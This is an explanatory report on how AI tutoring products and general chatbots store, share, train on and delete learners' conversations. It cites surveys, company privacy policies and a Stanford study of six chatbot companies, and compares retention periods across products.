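# What AI Tutoring Companies Do with Learners' Conversations

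## What a tutoring conversation record contains and who holds it

An AI tutoring product is a commercial service that uses a language model, a program that generates text in response to text, to help someone learn. Some products, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo, are built for tutoring. Others, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are general chatbots that learners use for homework, among other things. In both cases, the learner types or speaks, the model replies, and at least one company usually stores the exchange.

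The conversation record is everything that companies store about a tutoring chat. It includes the learner's prompts and the model's replies, uploaded files and photographs, voice recordings, and metadata such as the time, device and account. Some products also keep a memory file, a set of notes about the learner that the software carries from one chat to the next.

### How many learners use these tools

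Most school-age learners in the United States now use AI for schoolwork, though the share varies with the ages surveyed and what counts as AI. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 54% had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork and that one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork that way. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) reports a higher figure and covers any kind of AI, including the summaries at the top of search results. Of the 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 interviewed in March 2026, 86% used AI, and 85% of those users had turned to it for schoolwork, or about 73% of all the children.

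Pew's 54% is probably out of date already, because use was rising quickly while Pew was conducting its survey. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026) cites research by the institute RAND in which 62% of students, from middle school to college, used AI for homework in December 2025, up from 48% that May. Among middle schoolers alone, the share rose from 30% to 46%, K-12 Dive reports from the same research.

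*New HEPI and Kortext Report* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 95% of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates used AI and 94% used it to support assessed work. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) cites a Gallup and Lumina Foundation finding that 57% of US undergraduates use AI every week, which is a stricter measure than any use.

Income may matter more for teenagers' use of AI in schoolwork than for their use of it overall. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) reports that higher-income American parents encourage their teenagers to use AI more, and that this contributes to an income gap in its use for school. Common Sense Media found little difference by household income, but it compared AI use of every kind.

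Most tutoring conversations probably take place in products not designed for children's schoolwork. In the March survey, 38% of children had tried an AI learning tool such as Khanmigo, and 67% had tried a chatbot. When Common Sense Media asked which AI they used most, 40% named ChatGPT and 4% named an educational tool.

### Why the record reveals more than a grade

OpenAI's list of what it collects is a fair guide to what a large chatbot company can hold. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* counts prompts, files, images, audio, video and data from any connected service as "Content". OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) adds log data that the browser or device sends automatically, including the browser type and the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and often gives a rough location. ConductAtlas, a site that summarises company terms, also lists geolocation and the device's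 contacts, if the user chooses to connect them.

A tutoring conversation record contains much more detail about a learner than a grade does. If a pupil scores six out of ten on a fractions quiz, the gradebook shows only the score. The record of the hour she spent revising with a chatbot includes the wrong method she kept returning to, the point at which she asked what a denominator was, and the time, twenty to midnight. Records of help with written work contain even more. McClain and colleagues found that 35% of teens had used a chatbot to edit something they wrote, and a learner who pastes in successive drafts leaves a record of the arguments and sentences she dropped.

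Learners also reveal personal facts in passing. A pupil who asks for short sentences because of dyslexia has disclosed a diagnosis, which would also be easy to guess if the pupil made the same request for months without giving a reason. Switching into Polish halfway through a question suggests what the family speaks at home. A civics assignment on abortion may require the learner to argue a position, and the drafts show which side the learner found easier to argue. Children who find it hard to stay focused on assignments also generate more of this material. According to Common Sense Media, 56% of them use AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of other children.

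Learners also raise personal matters on purpose. Among children who use AI, 57% had asked it about their health or body and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 minors by Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, in which 29% had sought a chatbot's guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic and 26% had sought information or advice about puberty or sexual health. Pew's figure for teens seeking emotional support or advice is much lower, at 12%. Part of the gap must come from the wording, since a child can discuss a feeling without looking for support. These surveys don't show how often personal matters come up in the middle of homework. In a general chatbot this makes little difference to the record, because homework and personal conversations are kept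 under the same account.

The record can also include information about people who never used the product. A pupil who writes about her father's drinking puts information about his health in a company's database without his knowledge.

The record can also mislead. Among young AI users, 26% use it on a shared family device, so one child's questions may be saved in a sibling's history. A pupil drafting a first-person story about a violent home may type the same words as a pupil who lives in one. The age on the account may also be wrong, since Vilcarino reports that 47% of minors use apps, websites or platforms they are too young for.

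### The path of one message

Several computers, often belonging to different companies, sit between the learner's screen and the model. For a tutor that rents its model from another company, the usual order is as follows.

1. The learner types, speaks or photographs a question. The device may keep the draft, the photograph and a cached copy of the chat, which anyone else who uses that device may be able to open.

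2. The app encrypts the message and sends it over the internet. The home router or the school network can log that the device contacted the service, though not what the learner wrote. A school that has installed its own security certificate on the device is an exception, because its web filter can then decrypt the traffic and keep a copy.

3. The tutor company's server decrypts the message, checks the account and writes the text to a database, from which the learner later sees her chat history. Separate systems may log the IP address and the time, scan the text for signs of danger or abuse, and copy the whole database to a backup. The company often rents these machines from a cloud host.

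4. The server assembles a prompt for the model. A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the server has to send the context afresh each time: the company's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the chat, any memory notes, perhaps the pupil's school year, and the new message at the end. A remark about home in the first message therefore travels out again with the fifth, even if the fifth is only about commas. Some model providers offer to store the history themselves, which saves the resending and leaves a fuller copy with them.

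5. The model provider, meaning the company whose language model produces the replies, runs the prompt through the model. Its machines hold the text in working memory while they do so. They may also write the prompt and the reply to a log, commonly to detect misuse, and the contract between the two companies determines whether that happens and for how long. The request normally arrives under the tutor company's credentials, so the provider may not know who the learner is unless the text gives her away.

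6. The reply returns to the tutor's server, which stores it beside the question. The server may at this point update the memory file or a teacher's dashboard. Then it sends the reply to the device.

Voice conversations add a step because software has to turn the recording into text, and the company may keep both the recording and the transcript. When one company provides both the tutor and the model, as with ChatGPT, it controls steps three to five. There may still be nearly as many stored copies, but the learner has fewer companies to ask about them.

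Companies often assure schools that they encrypt messages. This encryption protects a message as it travels between these machines, but it doesn't stop the companies that receive the message from reading it.

### Controllers, processors and subprocessors

The terms for who is responsible for each copy come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The controller is the party that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. A subprocessor is a company that a processor hires, with the controller's authorisation, to handle some of the data. Several US state privacy laws also use the words controller and processor, but the federal law on student records has its own terms.

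The term "model provider" describes a company's technical job. Its legal role may be controller, processor or subprocessor, depending on who hired it and for what. Each role applies to a particular use of data, so one company can hold several at once. OpenAI, for example, is a controller when a teenager opens her own ChatGPT account and usually a processor when a university buys the service for its students.

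If a tutoring company handles conversations for a school and uses them for a purpose it chose itself, the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use, with a controller's duties, even if its contract calls it a processor. Much of the argument over secondary use, meaning any use beyond the tutoring the learner asked for, is about who chose the purpose.

### One question, three routes

A 14-year-old with an essay on *Of Mice and Men* due in the morning might paste half a draft into an AI tutor, ask for help with the ending, and explain that she is behind because her father has been drinking again and she spent two nights at her aunt's. Her message would contain her schoolwork, a claim about her father's health, and information about where she has been sleeping.

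Suppose first that she types them into ChatGPT on her phone, signed in to a consumer account, which a learner or parent opens under the company's public terms. The phone has a copy. OpenAI has the chat history, the logs and, if the memory feature is on, possibly a note about her family that affects a reply weeks later. Any hosting company OpenAI uses may store some of this too, but the school has none of it. OpenAI decides what the data is used for and is the controller. Its public terms and privacy policy apply, and the version depends on where she lives. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), for instance, covers the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. If she uses ChatGPT without an account, her browser still sends log data to OpenAI.

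Now suppose she signs in with an account that her school licenses from the company. The screen may look the same, but the school is ordinarily the controller, because it chose the product for its own educational purposes, and the company is its processor. The school's rules and its contract with the company govern the record, and she may never see the contract. The company stores the conversation on its servers for the school, and school administrators may be able to open or export it.

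In *ChatGPT Edu*, an undated article for Duke University's IT office, Belgaumi tells students that the university's agreements cover conversations under their Duke login but not those in the free public version of ChatGPT. Belgaumi also calls it a myth that faculty can see students' chats, and explains that access to student data needs high-level approval. This implies that a readable copy exists and that the protection consists of rules about who may open it. The article is advice from a student communications intern, so the contract would be better evidence.

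Some of Microsoft's terms for schools are now public. According to ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026), the company reached a legally binding agreement on privacy standards with the American Federation of Teachers, a large teachers' union, and said it would apply them from 1 November to every school it has contracts with. Microsoft may not sell the data it collects or use it for advertising or product development, and outside auditors are to check compliance. The ban on product development keeps Microsoft in the role of handling data for the school's purposes rather than its own. Google, the dominant supplier of education technology to American schools, had not said by mid-September whether it would offer anything similar.

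Whether school or consumer terms apply depends on the account a pupil signs in to, not on the device. Common Sense Media found that 44% of young AI users use it on a school computer or tablet, but a pupil who signs in to her own ChatGPT account on a school laptop is still under consumer terms. The 44% therefore cannot be used to estimate how many children a school contract covers.

The third possibility is a tutoring app that runs on another company's model. If her mother bought the subscription, the tutor company is the controller and its public terms apply to the family. The tutor company stores the chat and sends the text to the model provider, which may log it as the tutor company's processor. If the school bought the app, the school is the controller, the tutor company is its processor and the model provider is a subprocessor. In either case, a cloud host may hold another copy.

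If the tutoring app uses an OpenAI model, OpenAI's privacy policy is the wrong document for a parent to read, because it excludes data received this way and leaves it to OpenAI's agreements with business customers. The ConductAtlas summary of the US version in force since 10 September 2026 describes the same exclusion. The family is not a party to the agreement that governs the provider's copy, so it has to rely on what the tutor company chooses to disclose. The company can limit what it passes on, for example by leaving out the girl's name and account number, but it can't easily remove the mention of her father from the message itself. Schools may have many such arrangements to trace. Josh Golin of the online safety nonprofit Fairplay told the Associated Press that schools use thousands of AI-driven products from smaller firms.

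Learners also move between routes, sometimes because a school has closed one. Los Angeles has paused student use of AI through high school for a year, and New York City has done so in its elementary and middle schools. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) offers partial evidence of what pupils tend to do next. Of teens who use AI for schoolwork, 44% had met a block on a school network or device, and 59% of that group switched to a personal device. That is about a quarter of all teens who use AI for schoolwork. If they also signed in to a personal account, the company's public terms covered the conversation instead of the school's contract.

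## What the published terms tell learners

A learner with a consumer account can find out what the company does with her conversations only from its published terms, which consist of a privacy policy, terms of service and a varying number of help pages. It is less certain that she has meaningfully agreed to it, or that she could do anything if the company broke its terms.

### Notice, consent and contract

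*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of chatbot companies' policies, describes the American approach to notice, in which a business posts its data practices and consumers are responsible for reading them and deciding whether to use the service. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, can require a company to follow the practices it has posted. California's Consumer Privacy Act, which the study treats as the most comprehensive US privacy law, requires companies to list what personal information they collect, why, and who receives it, but doesn't forbid the collection. A company can therefore fully and accurately disclose a practice that most learners would refuse if asked.

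Consent means agreeing freely and knowingly. A pupil can't easily refuse a tutoring app that her teacher uses for homework, and she doesn't know what she has accepted if she clicks past the policy. Companies' own terms often require less. Khan Academy (2026) treats registering for its site, or merely browsing it, as agreement, and a user under 18 declares by signing up that a parent has reviewed and agreed to the terms. Younger children's accounts also need approval from a parent or school. Under the GDPR, a company can use data for some purposes without consent by claiming a "legitimate interest", meaning a business reason that the user's rights do not outweigh. Every company in the Stanford study that mentioned the GDPR in its policies claimed this basis for collecting data.

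Khan Academy counts its privacy policy as part of its terms, so its privacy promises are at least contractual, and a learner can enforce them. The same terms make enforcement hard. They require private arbitration and bar class actions, even though one pupil's loss from a misused chat would rarely justify a separate case. They also cap Khan Academy's liability at $100 or what the user paid before the claim, whichever is greater, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *khan academy terms of service*. Closing the account is the "only remedy" they give a user who dislikes one of Khan Academy's policies or practices. Khan Academy acknowledges that people in the European Union, the United Kingdom and some other places may have stronger rights under local consumer law.

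An individual who objects to a change in Khan Academy's terms has to stop using the service. But if Khan Academy changes how it uses education records in a way that harms students, a school that objects within thirty days can generally stay on the old terms until its contract or the school term ends.

### Forms of opacity

Even when terms are public, long and accurate, a careful reader can be unable to work out what happens to a conversation, often because the facts are scattered over several documents. To establish OpenAI's practices, King and colleagues had to read its main privacy policy, a data processing addendum and four pages of frequently asked questions. For nearly every company, they found practices described on secondary pages but not in the main policy. Most companies email their customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the secondary pages.

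Permissive words cause a different problem. Khan Academy's article on deletion tells users that it "may delete" Khanmigo conversations that have been inactive for 365 days or more, which allows the company to delete them but doesn't oblige it to. King and colleagues assumed that a company which says it "may" train on chats does so, unless the company explicitly rules it out. That is sensible caution for a user, but it is still an assumption about what the company does.

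Companies also leave purposes undefined. "Improving our services" could mean moving a button that pupils keep missing or training a model on their essays. Retention periods can be just as open-ended. Meta told users that it keeps information for as long as it needs it to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its own or others' interests, so a reader can't work out when the information will be deleted.

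Some companies change their terms by posting a new version. Khan Academy asks users to check its terms periodically and treats continued use as binding acceptance. It promises to make a reasonable effort to announce material changes by email or on the site, but changes that cover new functions take effect immediately. In an AI product, changes in how conversations are handled are likely to come from new functions.

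Finally, a learner using one company's tutor may also be subject to another company's terms. Khanmigo Lite is a version of the tutor that Khan Academy built inside ChatGPT. Khan Academy says that it neither receives users' names nor stores their Khanmigo Lite conversations. But the learner is using ChatGPT, so OpenAI's terms apply, and the rules can be quite different from those for Khanmigo itself. Under the consumer terms that King and colleagues read, OpenAI trained on chats unless the user opted out.

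### The Stanford study of six chatbot companies

King and colleagues examined what the largest American chatbot companies disclose about their use of chats, especially for training. They chose six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By one estimate, these companies hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market, so the findings cover the general chatbots where most tutoring conversations probably take place.

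For each company, the team started from the main privacy policy in force in May 2025 and followed its links to anything that covered the chatbot. They also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected the policies linked from the sign-up pages, chat window and settings. This produced 28 documents. The researchers labelled each passage by hand with the practice it described. The categories came mainly from the California act, with some from the GDPR and others that the researchers created for AI training. A second team member checked each person's labels. The researchers did not use language models for this work because they considered the models unreliable.

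Their first table compares practices. "Unclear" here stands for the team's "Not Specified", which covers both silence and ambiguous wording.

| Practice | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers a way to opt out | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps chats indefinitely | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
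| Personalises the chatbot | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allows accounts at ages 13 to 18 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second lists the sources of training data that each company acknowledges.

| Source | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uploaded documents | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
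| Uploaded images | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chats annotated by people | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| User feedback | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Public web pages | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licensed data | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Data from the company's other products | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

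The main finding is that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. For Amazon, the team relied on a notice in the chat window, because the company's written policies didn't mention AI training. Businesses that pay for the same models are typically left out of training unless they opt in. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, because businesses get by default a protection that consumers must find and switch on, if it exists. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues criticise for making refusal feel selfish.

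Individual cells in the tables are less dependable than the main finding, because some conflict with the paper's text. Google has a "Yes" for opting out, but the text says it offers no clear way to do so. The table indicates that Google does not train on uploaded images, but the text says it may. Amazon has a "No" for teenage accounts, but the text says it accepts users from age 13. On retention, the text goes further than the table, saying that all six companies seem to keep at least some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

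The companies also differed in how much they protect the content of chats. Only Microsoft said it removes details such as names, phone numbers and addresses from chats before training. Google and OpenAI disclosed that people review some conversations, and both warned users not to type anything they wouldn't want others to see.

The findings on children matter most for learners. Anthropic did not accept users under 18, though it didn't verify ages. Microsoft accepted teenagers and said it did not train on signed-in users under 18. Google trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted teenagers and did not explain whether they treated their chats differently, so King and colleagues concluded that these companies probably train on them by default. Their summary says that four of the six companies appear to include children's chats in training.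 That count must include Google's opt-in training, and it relies on the inference about the other three companies. The inference is reasonable, but a statement from any of the three could disprove it.

The study covers six large American companies, none of them a dedicated tutoring company, and does not cover every document they publish. It compares what the companies wrote, not what their software does, and researchers who record network traffic have found that the two can differ.

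Some of the policies have changed since May 2025. Anthropic used to train only on the chats of users who opted in, but in August 2025 it announced that it would train on chats unless users opted out. The study's tables already reflect this change. OpenAI has also replaced the US privacy policy that the team coded, most recently in September 2026, so some of the OpenAI entries may be out of date. For Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the tables describe the policies as of May 2025. Several of the companies revised their policies during the study, so a school or parent should check the current versions before relying on any row.

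### Five questions for Khanmigo

A practical test of a policy is whether a learner can find out from it how long the company keeps their chats, whether anyone trains on them, whether staff read them, who else receives them, and whether the learner can delete them. Khan Academy is a fair subject because it is a nonprofit that publishes a good deal about Khanmigo. Its privacy policy is dated 30 January 2026, and ConductAtlas' automatic tracker, *khan academy privacy policy*, had recorded no change to it by 21 October. The question about training needs two rows, one for Khan Academy and one for its model providers.

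| Question | Khan Academy's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| How long does it keep chats? | Up to 365 days in the chat history, after which it "may" delete them; longer for some copies | Ambiguous |
| Do outside model providers train on them? | No | Clear |
| Does Khan Academy train its own models on them? | It may use altered chats to improve its products | Absent |
| Do staff read them? | Yes, some of them | Clear |
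| Who receives them? | One or more of five AI suppliers | Ambiguous |
| Can the learner delete them? | Yes, on request, though some school accounts go through the school | Clear |

The privacy policy gives no retention period for chats, only a list of factors that Khan Academy considers. The help article on deletion gives the figures. Besides keeping chat history for 365 days, Khan Academy may keep chats flagged for moderation or sent in as feedback for up to two years, and research copies for up to two years after the study ends. It may also keep summaries of chats and a list of the learner's interests until she deletes her account, so a summary can remain after the conversation itself disappears from her history.

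Khan Academy says in the schools section of its policy that its contracts do not let outside model providers train on what users type. A family with a home account has to find a help page for international users, where Khan Academy makes a similar but slightly narrower promise to everyone, covering only "personal data".

Khan Academy is less clear about how it uses the chats itself. It reserves the right to use de-identified or pseudonymised Khanmigo conversations to improve its products, which may or may not include training a model. Its terms also give it an irrevocable licence over everything users type into its AI features and everything they get back. The part of the licence that covers providing services "to you and your authorized to evaluate service provider offerings" is evidently missing some words, so readers have to guess what it means. ConductAtlas' *AI Content License Grant*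 quotes the same words, so the mistake appears to be Khan Academy's.

Learners have to read two Khan Academy documents to find out whether staff read their chats. The policy says that Khan Academy manually reviews some "User Content", but only the terms define User Content to include what learners type to its AI tools and the replies. Neither document says what share of chats staff read, or whether they can see the learner's name.

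Khan Academy publishes a list of subprocessors that names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, OpenAI and OpenRouter as suppliers for its AI features. This is more specific than "trusted service providers", which the law in many places would also have allowed. The list doesn't show which company handled a particular chat. It also may not name every company that receives learners' chats, because OpenRouter passes requests on to models run by other companies. Khan Academy changes the list by editing the page.

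The terms are most favorable to learners on deletion. A learner can ask the support team to erase her Khanmigo conversations without closing her account. But she would have to read five separate pages to answer the five questions.

Another instruction in Khan Academy's terms affects all five answers. Khan Academy advises users, in capital letters, not to put personally identifiable information into AI features, and it makes parents responsible for teaching their children this. It repeats the advice in its AI guidelines. The advice is good, but a child explaining why her essay is late will not always follow it, and a policy written as if she does will understate what the company holds.

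### Better disclosure

ClassDojo, an American company best known for its classroom app, also runs Dojo Tutor, in which human tutors teach children over video and AI processes the transcripts. A chart in ClassDojo's *Dojo Tutor AI Transparency Note* lists, for each AI feature, what information goes in, what comes out, who sees it, which model companies receive it and how long each party keeps it. ClassDojo also links to earlier versions of its policies, so parents can compare the current wording with what they agreed to.

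ClassDojo's *Dojo Tutor Child Privacy Terms* (2026) answers most of the five questions, some of them well, and is clearest about training. The company says that outside AI companies may not train on any of the data, even after de-identification, and that it trains its own systems only on de-identified data. It names Anthropic and OpenAI as the model providers and describes a zero data retention contract with them. Under that contract, the providers do not save the transcripts or log them for human review, though they may keep some metadata from automated safety checks. Parents can request deletion by email.

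The retention terms are easier to misread. ClassDojo highlights a 14-day limit on session recordings, but the limit applies to the companies that run the video calls. Within those 14 days, ClassDojo may make its own copy and keep it for as long as the child's account is active. A parent who read only the heading "14-day deletion policy" would wrongly conclude that every recording is deleted within 14 days. The chart shows that staff review AI-written assessments of sessions, but it is vaguer about whether they watch the recordings. According to the note, the transcription company receives only the audio of a session, but according to the child terms, ClassDojo shares the meeting recordings, with no such limit. A detailed chart at least lets readers spot such discrepancies.

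Instructure (2025), which makes the Canvas learning platform used by many schools and universities, publishes an "AI Nutrition Fact" label for each of its AI tools, named after the panels on food packaging. Its AI privacy notice also names the models behind the tools, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Meta's M2M-100. These names only partly identify who receives learners' data. Anyone can download and run M2M-100, so its listing doesn't mean that Meta receives anything. The notice refers readers to the labels on Instructure's community site for details of each tool. The labels' short, standard format is good for comparing tools, but a student who reads only the privacy notice won't see them.

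Century, a British learning platform, handled a change of terms better than many. Its *Privacy Policy Update May 2026* (2026) summarised the main changes in plain language about a month before they took effect. The terms themselves are less satisfying. Century says that it passes no personally identifiable information through language models, but it makes schools responsible for ensuring that students don't include any in the work they submit, so its claim is reliable only if students leave that information out.

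### What users understand

Clearer terms would help only if people read them, and King and colleagues cite long-standing research finding that consumers rarely do. According to a 2008 estimate, reading the policies a person encounters would take hundreds of hours.

The recent evidence on chatbots suggests that people are suspicious in general and mistaken about particulars.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports on a survey of 300 people, who on average disagreed that their conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT would stay private. They also thought online companies collect too much personal information.

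*Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) covers 224 people who used ChatGPT in a work context. Of these, 84% believed that OpenAI guarantees the security of online communication channels. Its privacy policies don't explicitly promise this, though that doesn't show the channels are insecure. People with more privacy concerns used ChatGPT only slightly less often. The paper calls the correlation of -0.14 moderate, but concern accounts for only about 2% of the variation in use. Privacy concerns therefore don't reliably predict whether someone will hold back, and continued use is poor evidence that they have consented.

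There is less research on students. *Knowing the Rules Is Not Enough* (2026) found that only 39 of 151 university students, about 26%, knew of their institution's rules on generative AI, although it already had some. Those rules cover when students may use AI, not what companies do with their data. But if most of these students didn't know of rules they could get into trouble for breaking, students probably don't know a software company's retention terms any better.

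None of these surveys tested schoolchildren or asked anyone to find an answer in a tutoring company's terms. The closest evidence comes from King and colleagues, who found it difficult to answer their own questions from the companies' documents and thought it might be practically impossible for consumers.

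## How long conversations are kept and what deletion means

When a learner deletes a tutoring conversation, it usually disappears from her screen at once. The company may still keep a copy for a month, for several years or until a lawsuit ends, and the delete button doesn't show how long.

### Six meanings of "deleted"

The weakest form of deletion only hides a conversation from the learner, as ChatGPT's archive button does. An archived chat stays in the account until the user deletes it, according to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*. The delete button also hides the chat first, but OpenAI then has up to 30 days to erase it, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

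Erasing a conversation from active systems means removing it from the databases that run the service. This may not remove everything the learner considers part of the conversation. For example, ChatGPT can save a photographed worksheet separately, in an area called Library or Space, where it stays until the learner deletes it too.

Data takes longer to disappear from backups, because companies generally wait for old backups to expire rather than search them for one pupil's chat. OpenAI says its backups may hold a deleted Library file for up to 30 additional days. *Position*, a paper on the privacy risks of language models (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), reports that Google takes up to two months to delete data and may keep encrypted backups for up to six months. Khan Academy acknowledges keeping data in backups but doesn't say for how long.

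A company can also unlink a conversation from the learner's account and keep the text. OpenAI's 30-day deadline doesn't apply to chats it has de-identified and separated from the account. Unlinking gives the learner some protection, but it can prevent her from having the text deleted later, because the company may no longer know it is hers. And if she wrote that her father was drinking again and that she had slept at her aunt's, someone who knows the family might recognise her even without her name.

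A legal hold is a duty to preserve data for a court case or investigation. It overrides normal deletion, so the company removes the conversation from the learner's account but keeps a copy for its lawyers.

Under zero data retention, the company doesn't store prompts and replies after the session that uses them, so there is nothing to delete. None of these six meanings of deletion covers traces left in a model already trained on the conversation.

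### Retention periods by product

The retention periods below for general chatbots come from OpenAI's retention page, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The row for university accounts relies mainly on OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*. For dedicated tutors, the sources are McGraw Hill's *Learning Coach FAQs*, ClassDojo's *AI Transparency Note*, Khan Academy's deletion article and Century's summary of its new policy. The last column shows how recent each company's wording is. Dojo Tutor's wording is the oldest, so parents should check for changes before relying on that row.

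| Product | If the learner does nothing | If she deletes a chat | Longer periods | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer account | No time limit | Up to 30 days | De-identified chats; security or legal needs, with no limit | Nov 2026 |
| Gemini, consumer account | 18 months; she can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Up to 2 months, and up to 6 for backups | Chats read by reviewers, and feedback: up to 3 years | Aug 2026 |
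| Claude, consumer account | No fixed limit | Up to 30 days | Flagged chats: 2 years; safety scores: 7 years; feedback: 5 years; de-identified training copies: 5 years | July 2026 |
| ChatGPT Edu | The university decides | Up to 30 days | Legal needs | July 2026 |
| Khanmigo | 365 days, after which Khan Academy "may" delete | On request, with no deadline | Flagged chats and feedback: up to 2 years; research copies: 2 years after the study; summaries and finished documents: life of the account | June 2026 |
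| Learning Coach | Personal data: 3 years | Not stated | Not stated | July 2026 |
| Dojo Tutor | Transcripts: while the account is active | On a parent's request | Legal, security or policy needs, with no limit | Nov 2025 |
| Century | Six months after the school's subscription ends | Not stated | Data that Century controls itself: 6 years | May 2026 |

How long a company keeps undeleted chats probably matters most, since many learners will never delete anything. A pupil who opens a ChatGPT account at 13 could still have her first questions about fractions on file at 18. Of the three general chatbots, only Gemini deletes old chats by default.

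A university that buys ChatGPT Edu can keep chats indefinitely or for a fixed time, such as 90 or 180 days. In its training material for business customers, OpenAI says that chats are kept indefinitely by default and that 90 days is the shortest limit an Enterprise customer can set. Edu probably works the same way, because OpenAI covers both plans together on its help page. Removing a student from the university's workspace doesn't delete her chats. If the university keeps chats indefinitely, hers remain after she graduates, and she gets them back if it adds her again.

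McGraw Hill, a textbook publisher, says that its AI tutor, Learning Coach, uses students' inputs "during the duration of the session only". It also says that it records every input and output for quality assurance and product improvement, and deletes personal data after three years. Both statements can be true if the session limit applies to what the tutor can access and the three years to McGraw Hill's own copy. A student who read only the first statement could wrongly conclude that none of her conversation was kept after the session.

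ClassDojo gives conflicting accounts of how long it may keep its copies of Dojo Tutor's session recordings. According to one part of its chart, it may keep them for as long as the child's account is active, and according to another, for up to an additional year.

Century's six months start when the school's subscription ends, not when the pupil finishes a piece of work. If the school renews every year, an eleven-year-old's answers could still be there when she leaves at sixteen, unless Century or the school deletes them sooner. A subscription can also prolong storage at Khan Academy, which may delete accounts after two years without activity but counts any account in a current school district subscription as active. Essays that a pupil wrote with Khanmigo's Writing Coach can therefore remain long after the chats have gone.

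### Flags, reviewers and feedback

Companies keep some deleted conversations longer because of something that happened before the deletion, which the learner may not know about. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores, which record how the system classified it, for up to seven. These systems might mistakenly flag a student's questions about nerve agents for a history essay. OpenAI has a general exception for security and gives no maximum period. Mireshghallah and Li object that companies don't explain what triggers these systems. But if companies always erased deleted chats, someone planning to hurt a classmate could use deletion to destroy the evidence.

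Google keeps a copy of a chat for up to three years if its human reviewers have read it, along with related information such as the language, device type and location. Deleting the chat from the user's account doesn't remove this copy. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers.

Rating a reply can also extend how long a company keeps a conversation. If a Gemini user has turned off Keep Activity, the setting that saves chats to the account, Google normally keeps her chats for 72 hours. If she then sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of her chats, including any uploads, and may keep them for up to three years. A pupil who reports a wrong algebra answer could therefore also send Google a conversation about her parents from the night before. Anthropic keeps data connected with feedback for five years. Mireshghallah and Li reported ten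 years in 2025, so Anthropic has apparently halved the period.

The companies still store temporary chats, but for less time. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours.

### The limits of zero data retention

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible business customers that the company won't retain prompts or replies after processing a request. The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps so that staff can review and report them.

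This promise applies only to the model provider. Dojo Tutor has contracts of this kind, but ClassDojo keeps the transcripts itself, and the transcription company may hold them for up to 30 days. The contracts still help because they leave fewer companies with a copy. Without such a contract, a model provider usually stores the text for a while. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic normally takes up to 30 days to delete what business customers send through its API, the connection that tutoring apps use.

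Whether a tutoring company can get zero data retention also depends on which model it uses. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced a 30-day retention rule for Anthropic's most capable models on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* currently lists Claude Fable 5.2 as one of them. Anthropic argues that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, so its safety systems need a stored record to search.

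Many businesses objected to Anthropic's data retention rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic discussed the rule with more than 100 business customers, and that those in regulated industries found it especially hard to work with. In September, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention as a temporary measure. It plans to replace this with a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. The temporary offer covers customers' "own internal business applications", and Anthropic may also let certain products built on Claude offer the option to their own business customers. A tutor sold to families doesn't obviously qualify, so a tutoring company that upgrades from an older Claude model to Fable 5.2 might have to withdraw a promise that its model provider stores nothing.

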